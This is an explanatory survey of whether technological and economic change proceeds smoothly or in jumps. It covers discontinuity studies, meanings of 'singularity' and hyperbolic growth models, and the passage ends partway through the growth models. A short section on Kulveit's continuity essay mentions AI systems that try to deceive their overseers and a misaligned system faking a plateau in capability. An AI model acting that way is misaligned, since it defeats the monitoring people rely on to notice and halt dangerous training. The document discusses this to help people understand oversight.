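# Can technological and social change proceed without sudden jumps?

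## What counts as a jump

Technological and social change means change in what people can make, what they know and how they organise themselves. It has been regular enough to extrapolate for long periods, but a single invention has sometimes brought decades of expected progress at once. Researchers in economics, the history of technology and artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether change can stay smooth indefinitely or whether self-reinforcing growth must eventually jump or accelerate out of control.

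The dispute mainly concerns four variables. Economic output is the value of the goods and services an economy produces. AI capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks AI systems can do, and compute is the computing power developers use to train, run and experiment on those systems. Institutions are the laws, states and social norms that govern the other three. Whether these variables move smoothly affects how well forecasters can predict them, because extending a trend fails when the trend breaks. It also affects how much time legislatures, companies and safety teams have to respond between the first sign of a change and its full effect.

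### Four kinds of path

A *jump*, or discontinuity, is a step that puts a measure many years ahead of its past trend. The research group AI Impacts, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), expressed the size of such steps in years, with ten years of progress at once as the usual minimum. Suppose a measure has risen by two units a year and last stood at 600, and five years later a new device takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the device counts as a 95-year jump. AI Impacts explains in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* that, because the elapsed time is subtracted, a field that stands still for a century and then returns to its old trend in a single step has not jumped.

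A *trend break* is a lasting change in the rate of growth rather than a step in the level. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year until about the time of the first jet-propelled cars, and by 164 miles per hour a year after that. AI Impacts compared the records with a single straight line through all of them and found no jump of ten years or more. In other cases, a jump and a trend break happened together. The Fairey Delta 2, an experimental British aircraft, put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of trend in 1956, and the average yearly gain went from 16 to 129 miles per hour. At the time, one surprising point isn't enough to tell whether the faster pace will last, so AI Impacts generally starts a new trend only at the third point of an apparently faster period.

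In *super-exponential growth*, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant, as with a deposit at fixed interest. Super-exponential growth needs neither a step nor a kink. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If the pattern held for a year, the measure would end at about 310 times its starting value, compared with roughly three times at a steady 10 per cent a month. That is extremely fast, but the measure would still have a finite value on every future date.

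In *singular growth*, by contrast, the modelled quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, a quantity equal to 100 divided by the number of years left before a fixed day is 10 with ten years to go, 100 with one year to go and 36,500 with one day to go. It has no finite value on the day itself. People often confuse singular and super-exponential growth, which Ord traces to the equation economists commonly use for self-reinforcing growth, in which every super-exponential path is also singular. Other equations allow super-exponential growth that is not singular, so rising growth rates on a chart do not by themselves show that a quantity is heading for infinity at a finite date.

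### Steep slopes and the time to respond

None of these definitions settles whether anyone could keep up. In *Continuity Assumptions*, a 2022 essay, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit contrasts two cliffs. One is the Heaviside step function, which jumps from zero to one with nothing in between. The other is a continuous curve with a section so steep that it looks the same from a distance. Kulveit considers differing intuitions about which cliff describes AI to be one of the main sources of disagreement about AI safety, including the long dispute between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

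He argues that the difference matters because a continuous path contains intermediate systems. An AI system that tries to deceive its overseers and does it badly would appear before one that does it expertly. Researchers could study the earlier system, test remedies on it, and halt training when some critical variable began to change faster. A true step has no intermediate systems, and a method that worked below the step may fail above it without warning.

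One reader of the essay objected by imagining a new algorithm that goes from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours. The path is continuous, yet it seems to offer none of the promised benefits. Kulveit replied that an algorithm that learns so fast would probably have had impressive predecessors, and that the developer would still choose whether to continue training past the human level. The first reply is a guess about how such algorithms arise, and the second holds only if somebody is monitoring the system at the right moment and can trust the measurements. Another reader pointed out that a misaligned system might fake a plateau.

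In practice, a change counts as a jump if it takes less time than people need to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out. A rise that takes one day is effectively a jump for an overseer who checks weekly, but not for one who checks hourly and has the authority to stop the run. Continuity therefore gives people an opportunity to intervene, but that opportunity can be too short to use. Kulveit himself writes that continuity does not imply safety.

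Change can also come too fast for institutions to respond even when the curve of progress has an ordinary shape. Ord imagines AI assistance that makes AI research follow exactly the path it would have taken anyway, only ten times faster. Progress does not approach infinity, but each year brings a decade's worth of it while the surrounding institutions work at their old speed.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

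In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well behaved, most simply by going to infinity. The word entered discussions of history through Stanislaw Ulam's (1957) obituary of his friend John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. This is Ulam's paraphrase, in a paragraph otherwise about changes in what a civilisation values, and it doesn't mention thinking machines. In his 1955 Fortune magazine essay, *Can we survive technology*, von Neumann wrote that the industrial revolution had run into an absolute limit on the geographical and political room into which technology could expand, room that had until then been a safety factor. He expressly did not mean a limit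 on technological progress itself.

The idea of an *intelligence explosion* has a separate origin in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could presumably do the same, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. His argument describes a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. It does not specify how long each round takes or how much each adds, so the argument does not by itself imply infinite or even super-exponential growth.

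The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the two strands together. According to the philosopher David Chalmers (2016), in *The Singularity*, Vinge introduced the term in a 1983 opinion article and made it more widely known with *Technological Singularity* (1993), which began as a talk at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. The 1993 article describes the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded". Vinge reported that science-fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future, because their most careful extrapolations soon ended in something unknowable. In this sense, the singularity is a *prediction horizon*, a limit on what forecasters can foresee. Vinge quoted both Ulam and Good, and remarked that von Neumann appeared to have normal progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of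 the singularity. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

The word "singularity" has continued to gain new meanings. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) counted nine in the literature and found that Vinge's article alone mixed several. The three main groupings were accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The last meaning on his list was infinite progress in finite time, which he said few people, if any, find plausible. Sandberg complained that the word's mathematical associations had encouraged critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. In his view, when a growth model goes to infinity, it has probably stopped applying and something it leaves out takes over. Physicists still use Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, though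 both contain singularities.

An event or process can be a singularity in one of these senses but not in another. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher in which supply and demand set a price step by step. For some settings the price moves chaotically, so small errors in the starting data grow exponentially and forecasts soon become worthless. The model then has a prediction horizon, although the price itself never grows explosively. Chalmers notes that an intelligence explosion might push speed and intelligence to the limits of physics without being a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. In one of Sandberg's nine meanings, the singularity is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, when progress begins to slow. A study by D. J. LePoire fitted such a curve to the history of physics and put its midpoint in 1925. A claim that a singularity is near, or has not happened, therefore has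 no definite meaning unless the speaker says which sense they mean.

### How the measure shapes the curve

Whether change looks smooth on a graph depends on what the vertical axis shows. Three AI systems, released a year apart, might complete 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent of their tasks correctly.

| Reliability | Gain over the previous system | Mean number of tasks between failures | The same number as a power of ten |
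|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 10 | 1 |
| 99% | 9 points | 100 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 points | 1,000 | 3 |

A chart of reliability shows progress flattening out. A chart of tasks between failures shows tenfold growth each year, which becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. All three charts describe the same systems correctly, and which one matters depends on how the systems are used. A person who checks every answer may hardly notice the step from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliability, but it matters a great deal to a firm that wants to leave a system alone through 500 consecutive tasks.

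A milder pattern of improvement can produce singular growth. Suppose the failure rate starts at 10 per cent and falls by one percentage point a year. The mean number of tasks between failures is then 10 at the start, 20 after five years and 100 after nine, and it goes to infinity in the tenth year. This is the same curve as the earlier example of singular growth, 100 divided by the years remaining, yet reliability has only risen in a straight line to 100 per cent. Ord borrows a distinction from physics to describe such cases. A coordinate singularity comes from the choice of measure. The equations of 1916, for example, appeared to have a singularity at the edge of a black hole, and physicists took decades to recognise it as an artefact. An essential singularity, like the one at the black hole's centre, remains under every change of coordinates.

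Ord applies the warning to the time horizon, a much-quoted statistic published by the AI evaluation organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks of any length, within the kinds of computer work in METR's test. That would not mean infinite intelligence, since the same model might still be poor at learning from few examples or at original work.

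Some conclusions about growth depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players, but Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Switching between a measure and its logarithm can also change whether growth is super-exponential. It doesn't change whether growth is singular, meaning that the quantity goes to infinity on some date, because the logarithm goes to infinity on the same date. A singularity does disappear on a scale with a ceiling, such as a percentage.

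Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on human perception. Sandberg describes a simple model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from far below the human level. People notice differences in ability near their own level much more easily than differences well below it. The machines therefore seem to stand still for a long time and then shoot through the human range, even though their improvement never sped up.

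Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on the chart's horizontal axis. In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit observes that the advance of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two programs that play the board game Go, looks much less like a jump when plotted against learning effort instead of calendar time. Effort may be the better axis for the science of machine learning, but calendar time is more useful to a regulator, since laws take months or years to pass regardless of how much training happens in the meantime.

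Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on what is measured. A better machine for removing seeds from cotton might change the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of a dollar's worth of clean cotton, the number of injuries and the price of cotton, all of which AI Impacts lists as possible measures. AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was a jump of 10 to 25 years in output per worker, though probably not a large one in cost. Anyone determined to find a jump can find one in a sufficiently obscure statistic, so it is more useful to look at measures that people had reason to care about beforehand. Institutional change can look sudden by one measure and gradual by another. Any count of laws moves in steps because a statute comes into force on a single day, while the share of firms that comply may rise slowly for years.

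Even with the measure fixed, whether something counts as a jump depends on the trend that an analyst projects forward. The Great Eastern, a British steamship of the 1850s, was far larger than any ship before it. AI Impacts compared it with the record of Royal Navy warships and found a jump of around 400 years if the expected trend is exponential, but only 11 or 13 years if it is a hyperbola, which already curves steeply upward. The spacing of the data can matter as much. In Ord's example, research proceeds at ten times its old speed. Yearly measurements would show ten years of progress in one year, which is nine years ahead of the trend and too little to count as a jump by the usual minimum. Measurements every two years would show twenty years of progress in two, so the same steady acceleration would count as an 18-year jump.

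## How often technologies have jumped

The size of a jump depends heavily on the measure and the assumed trend, so a useful count needs many measures and one procedure for all of them. AI Impacts worked on such a count for several years, and Katja Grace reported the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The researchers examined 37 technological trends, including the height of the tallest structure, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the price of books. They found ten events that each put some measure more than a century ahead of a clear past trend.

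| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
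| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of mass | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

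Another five events put a measure between 10 and 100 years ahead of a clear trend. They were the warship HMS Warrior, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2, some pellets that reached space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa, a skyscraper in Dubai. A further 48 events were ten or more years ahead, often over a hundred, but the earlier data were too sparse or erratic for Grace to find the departures clearly remarkable. AI Impacts calls a jump *robust* when a researcher judges that it clearly breaks with an established trend, so 15 of the 63 events count as robust.

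The project's published counts vary. Grace's post opens with 37 trends and closes with 38, the number on the main project page. An earlier version of that page listed 68 jumps in 17 trends, while AI Impacts now lists 88 in 20. There are more jumps than events because one event can produce several jumps, as when a tower breaks several height records at once. Grace expects many small errors to remain, but would be surprised if more than three entries joined or left the list of robust events.

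### Turning progress into years

The size of a jump, measured in years, depends on the earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts calculates that rate as the average between two earlier points that a researcher picks, rather than by fitting a curve. It assumes that a trend is either linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and leans towards exponential when in doubt.

Explosives show how much the choice between a linear and an exponential trend can matter. In Grace's round figures, the best explosive went from about 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT, weight for weight, over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons then had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. On a linear trend of 1.5 units per thousand years, that gain of 4,498 units represents roughly 3 million years of progress. On an exponential trend, power had doubled every 500 years, so going from 2 to 4,500 takes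 a little over 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years. With more exact dates and strengths, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the exponential figure at about 7,000 years. The linear and exponential answers differ by a factor of several hundred, but there is a jump under every reasonable choice of trend. Even an exponential that leaves out early gunpowder gives more than 3,000 years.

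The Great Eastern is a much weaker case, because it was 400 years ahead of trend only if the trend was not hyperbolic. The growth of Royal Navy warships did look like a hyperbola, reaching infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve, no ship of any size could have been much more than a decade ahead of trend. The Navy's record has eight or eleven jumps, depending on the measure of size, if the trend is linear or exponential, and none if it is hyperbolic. However, the hyperbola predicted later ships poorly, since by many measures it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern. Grace wonders whether shipbuilders followed the curve until they hit a new constraint.

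The forecaster Nuño Sempere checked the case separately in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. Using the length of passenger ships, he put the jump at 41 years, because nobody built a longer one until 1899. His figure measures how long the ship kept its lead, not how far ahead of the old trend it was. Sempere also looked at the time needed to travel round the Earth. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was one year ahead of trend if travel time had been falling linearly, and 27.5 years ahead if it had been falling exponentially. The linear trend is hard to defend here because it would soon have predicted negative travel times.

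### What produced the jumps

Some of the largest jumps happened because a technology had to reach a threshold on one measure before its progress on another counted. Aeroplanes became faster throughout the 1900s and 1910s, but this didn't affect the Atlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. With enough range, it would have been six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. By 1919, when Alcock and Brown crossed in a modified bomber, aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the best liner, so their flight added all the gains in speed since 1903 to the record at once.

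A ballistic missile has to start very fast to cross the Atlantic, because it is unpowered for most of its flight. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, Grace calculates that the shortest crossing requires about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in the military record at the time had flown at 288 knots. Any ballistic missile that could make the crossing would therefore be centuries ahead of the old trend. The Soviet R-7 of 1957 flew at around 10,000 knots, and it cut the minimum time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

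Grace points out that a forecaster could have predicted this jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds and one could calculate the speed at which a rocket's range would span an ocean. Sempere is less hopeful about forecasting, based on the round-the-world speed records, in which planes replaced ships and a rocket then replaced planes. Nobody could have predicted rockets by extrapolating the speed of ships. I think the evidence allows both to be right, because the warning was in the new technology's own trend rather than in the past records.

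The transatlantic telegraph cables fit the same pattern, since a cable that stops short of the far shore carries no messages. Telegraphs already worked on land, but until 1858 the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The new cable took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words. At that speed, a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words, so the cable was an enormous jump for short messages but perhaps no progress for long ones. It failed after about a month, and its successor took another eight years, mostly for lack of support.

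A second source of jumps is a newly discovered physical phenomenon. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, and by 1960 the best nuclear weapon was 5 million times as powerful. AI Impacts attributes this leap to the huge gap between the energy of chemical reactions and that of nuclear ones, though people often attribute it to the chain reaction, which requires a critical mass of material. Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) distinguishes the year-to-year leap in the best weapon anyone could build from the sudden change in a single nuclear pile, which goes from almost inert to extremely reactive within moments as fissile material accumulates.

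Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, improved slowly for decades after 1911. Physicists took the leading theory of 1957 to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and the following year they found a related compound that did so above 90 kelvin. Related materials, known as cuprates, reached about 125 kelvin by 1988. This jump may not be typical of advances in basic science. Grace counted about 70 advances of comparable standing in the twentieth century, and suspects that far fewer of them immediately gave people a new capability.

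Other jumps came from a surge of spending or ambition. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Germany used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away, sending shells 25 miles into the air. The gun was meant to frighten Parisians. It carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and could hit nothing smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building. The best explanation Grace could find for the steamship Great Eastern is that its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. Its owners apparently never filled its cargo holds and ran it at a loss for years. It later laid the second Atlantic cable.

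The pyramids probably belong here too, although Grace does not say what drove them. Over seven thousand years, the height of the tallest structures grew from 5 to 13 metres. The Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 metres, and within about a century four more record pyramids raised the height to 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. When a jump depends on one ruler's or engineer's determination, the record can stand for a very long time because nobody else has a reason to repeat the expense.

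The George Washington Bridge in New York combined several causes of sudden jumps. Its site was unusually valuable, and it is now the busiest road bridge in the world. Its design also relied on a new theory, not yet confirmed, that long decks need less stiffening because their own weight holds them steady. The deck was about 350 times as long as it was thick, when the usual ratio was 60.

In many other trends, progress sped up after the jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the cuprates and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. The record for the brightest artificial light rose by about half a per cent a year until researchers used argon flashes in 1943, then by an average of 90 per cent a year over the next 65 years, mainly through lasers. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it.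 Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump.

If that relationship is real, a jump is a warning of more fast progress to come. Grace calls the relationship a quick observation that needs checking. Some of these cases may only be trend breaks, because widely spaced records can make a steady speed-up look like a jump.

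### Where jumps are common and where they are rare

AI Impacts sorted its 38 measures by what they describe. A *product feature* is one desirable property of a usable thing, such as the size of a ship. A *technical feature* is a basic physical quantity, such as the intensity of light. A *performance measure* is closer to the purpose of the whole activity, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day.

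| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps per trend | Large jumps (100+ years) per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

These counts include the jumps that Grace did not consider robust, and the groups are small. Still, the difference between features and performance is large, and the individual cases suggest why. A builder who cares about a single feature can sacrifice everything else for it, as the makers of the Paris Gun sacrificed accuracy and payload. A measure that also reflects what was sacrificed will rise much less. For example, the Great Eastern stands out for its size but would hardly stand out on a chart of profit per ship.

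Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. By AI Impacts' rough estimates, in 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to manufacture, or $111,000 with the cost of the Manhattan Project spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. That figure covers only the explosive, so it understates the cost of conventional weapons. Even so, nothing suggests that explosive power suddenly became cheap in 1945. The online essay *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* likewise puts wartime manufacturing costs at about the same level as those of conventional explosives, but estimates that by 1950 nuclear attack cost a tenth as much as firebombing per person killed. AI Impacts did not have a long enough price series to tell whether that later fall was a jump.

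The researchers also found no jump from several famous inventions. Penicillin did not bring a jump of ten years in American syphilis cases or deaths, and the steepest fall in deaths began slightly before the drug could have been in wide use. Among patients who took their treatment, penicillin seems to have been barely more effective than the treatment it replaced. It was far less unpleasant, but the older treatment had itself only recently displaced mercury and deliberate infection with malaria, so syphilis treatment was already improving fast. Breech-loading rifles fired no faster than some other guns of their day. The energy of particle accelerators rose fairly smoothly. So did the capacity of communication lines multiplied by their length from 1840 to 2015, including the years when the Atlantic cables were laid. The two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, contained no jump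 of ten years either.

All ten trends that looked linear in some periods and exponential in others contained jumps, compared with about half of the 20 trends with a consistent shape. This comparison is partly circular, because a jump can itself make a trend's shape inconsistent.

Most of the jumps date from after 1800, when the records are better, but seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960. Part of the reason may be that jumps are measured in years of progress at the previous pace. A century of progress in explosives at the old pace was an improvement of only 15 per cent, while for a technology that doubles every two years it would be 50 doublings, or a factor of about a thousand trillion. Large jumps are therefore easy to find in slow trends and almost impossible to find in fast ones. The Washington Monument exceeded the all-time height record by about 9 metres in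 1884, and this counted as a jump of more than a century because the record had barely moved for so long.

### From a list of jumps to a base rate

At least one large and robust jump appeared in 32 per cent of the trends. The researchers went looking for jumps, so this figure does not estimate the chance that an arbitrary technology will jump. They collected around ninety suggestions from social media, personal contacts and a public bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. They then favoured the cases that looked promising and had usable data. AI Impacts therefore describes its results as a loose upper bound on the frequency of jumps in similar trends. The figure could also be too low, because the team examined some trends for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

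A rate of jumps means little without a limit on which measures count, because anyone can define as many narrow measures as they like, so the total number of jumps in history has no fixed value. AI Impacts excluded contrived measures, such as the rate at which one grocery shop delivered seltzer to Grace's street around the time her household discovered that it was the cheapest. It also excluded measures that start from zero. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an AI Impacts page on artificial general intelligence, gives the example of the first scooter of a particular brand, and treats the increase from zero scooters to one as infinitely many years of progress in one step.

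In the trends that AI Impacts chose, large, robust jumps accounted for an average of 14 per cent of all progress, and 38 per cent in trends with at least one such jump. Even in those trends, most progress usually came in smaller steps. Large, robust jumps occurred on average about once per trend per thousand years. Grace still concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, partly because the team kept finding them where it had not been looking.

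Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably did not have jumps in mind. After reading up on each one, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which gives a base rate of 24 per cent. If a third of those proved large and robust under stricter inquiry, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8 per cent. That fraction is an assumption, and the other judgements are one person's quick impressions. Sempere admits that his interest in the subject may have led him to see too many jumps. But his method could include technologies that AI Impacts had to leave out because they lack good numerical records.

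A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the two percentages are shares of different groups. Sempere's 24 per cent is the share of all technologies that look like strong candidates, while the 32 per cent is the share of strong candidates that were confirmed by measurement. AI Impacts had already studied seven of the twelve technologies that Sempere classed as big jumps, and had confirmed three. If the same share of all twelve were confirmed, about five of the 50 technologies would count as jumps, close to Sempere's own guess of four. Seven cases are a small sample, but roughly one technology in ten seems the most reasonable estimate from the two studies.

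Even that figure depends on how broadly one defines a technology. The same researcher noted that Sempere's list includes fields as broad as robotics and products as narrow as condoms, and a broad field has many more places where a jump could occur. Sempere checked his data and found big jumps in 24 per cent of each group, but medium-sized jumps in 29 per cent of the broad fields and 10 per cent of the narrow ones.

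Sempere also estimated that technologies took an average of 88 years to jump, leaving out printing and counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. From this he estimates that a technology that will jump at some point has about a 1 per cent chance of doing so each year, and one chosen at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance. The average includes only technologies that have already jumped, so the true waits could be longer. In comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a debate whose participants kept using a base rate of 5 per cent, he argued that big jumps are much more common than that. His examples included the Bessemer process for making steel, one of several cases he describes as cheap physical tricks.

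Some of Sempere's readers questioned how useful such a rate is. One argued that a jump in results can simply reflect a jump in resources, and that forecasters should treat the two separately because they can often predict spending. By that standard, several of AI Impacts' cases reflect changes in budgets more than changes in technology. Another reader considered the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress almost useless for judging risk, since a historian with enough archival research can make nearly any development look smooth. He proposed asking instead whether the effects were sudden for other groups and their decision-making, as with European ships seen by the Aztecs or by Tokugawa Japan. Sempere replied with the example of radar, which went through many versions during the Second World War, each a little better than the last. He still counts it as a jump because progress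 was so fast, and German submarines became much less effective once the Allies deployed it.

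## Population and economic output over the long run

A ship or a weapon can make decades of progress at once while the wider economy hardly changes. World population and world output each combine the effects of thousands of inventions, and modern records of them show no jump like the one in explosive power when nuclear weapons arrived in 1945. The dispute is about their growth rates. On one reading, growth has sped up along a single curve for thousands of years, and that curve, if extended, reaches infinity this century. On another, growth was fairly steady except for two or three abrupt changes of pace.

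### Infinite population by November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve to them. Many animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded, because their members compete for food. The researchers supposed that people are different because they communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better and should grow faster. The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that exponential growth needs no such interaction. If two towns each grow by 2 per cent a year, their combined population also grows by 2 per cent. A growth rate that rises with total numbers makes sense only if people in one place gain from people in another, for instance by copying their inventions.

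The best-fitting curve put world population at 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026 (strictly, the years raised to the power 0.99). Apart from the 179 billion, this is the same curve as the earlier example of singular growth, 100 divided by the years remaining. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. On such a curve, the yearly growth rate is roughly one divided by the years remaining, so it is 1 per cent with a century to go and 10 per cent with a decade to go. The researchers gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported their warning that people would not starve but be "squeezed to death". In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) thinks the choice of a Friday the 13th suggests they were being tongue-in-cheek.

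Michael Kremer (1993) offered an economic explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* by combining two assumptions. The first is that ideas are *nonrival*, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for anyone else, so a larger population produces more inventions for everybody to share. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits population, so better farming leads to more people instead of richer ones. Together they imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, and Kremer found support for this in estimates reaching back to one million BC. He also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth. This supports the mechanism without relying on the exact shape of the world population curve.

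### How the population curve bent

Population kept up with the formula's curve for decades. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The online essay *End of the world in 2026?* dates the divergence to around 2000. For mid-2024, the formula gives about 76 billion people, while the United Nations (2024) estimated 8.2 billion.

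The population growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 according to Roodman, and had halved by 2020. From about 1980 the curve implied faster growth than the world had ever recorded, and by mid-2024 it implied about 40 per cent a year. Someone tracking only total population would still have found it above the curve in 1987, almost twenty years after the growth rate peaked.

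Kremer's model assumes that higher output leads to more people. For most of history it did, but over the past century or so richer societies have generally had fewer children. Demographers call this change the *demographic transition*, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1998) presents a model that moves from the first pattern to the second. In its early phase, technology improves slowly and population growth absorbs all the gains. As technology speeds up, education becomes more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. Population growth then slows while income per head rises, so the explosion ends without any cause from outside the model.

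The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and be around 10.2 billion in 2100. It gives an 80 per cent probability of a peak within this century, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier, mainly because fertility has fallen rapidly in populous countries. The projection for 2100 has dropped by 700 million in ten years, so the exact peak is unreliable. Neither the old projection nor the new one shows population approaching infinity or collapsing this century.

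A curve that fits past data well can still fail as a forecast. This one matched two thousand years of population estimates, but the population growth rate peaked within eight years of its publication. The curve failed because higher output no longer led to more people, which broke the feedback loop. More people could still produce more ideas, and more ideas still raised output. The population figures available in 1960 could hardly have revealed the change, since they came from centuries in which higher output did lead to more people.

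Population growth was also a runaway trend that ended without a jump in either direction. The growth rate took about fifty years to halve, in large part because a baby needs a couple of decades to become a parent. The slowdown also depended on couples deciding that two children were enough, and a company that reinvests its profits in more machines makes no comparable decision. This shows that self-reinforcing growth can fade smoothly, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a feedback loop with different steps and a much shorter generation time.

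### One curve for ten thousand years of output

World output kept accelerating a little longer than population did. Paul Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of the world economy took, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The first doubling after the year 0 took 1,000 years and the next about 600. The doubling that ended in 1900 took 40 years, the one that ended in 1960 took 20, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. The next doubling took longer, at 20 years, and by Roodman's figures output doubled again between 2000 and 2019.

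Roodman modelled output because he considers it a better sign than population of a society's capacity to innovate. His series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is simply four million people at a subsistence income of $400 each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. The core of the model is a short equation:

growth rate = *s* × (output)^*B*

Here *s* is a constant, and *B* is the *scale effect*, the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to the size of the economy. Growth is exponential when *B* is zero, and any value above zero produces singular growth. In Kremer's model *B* is one, so the growth rate is proportional to size. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent.

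Roodman's main innovation is his treatment of chance. Earlier researchers usually drew a curve through the data and treated each point's distance from the curve as a separate error. In Roodman's model, a shock affects everything that follows. For example, a plague that delayed the invention of the wheel would also delay everything people later built with wheels. He took the mathematics from models of financial markets and ran 10,000 simulated histories. In one batch of 20, the economy exploded by 3000 BC in one history and had still not exploded by AD 5000 in others. The actual record stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

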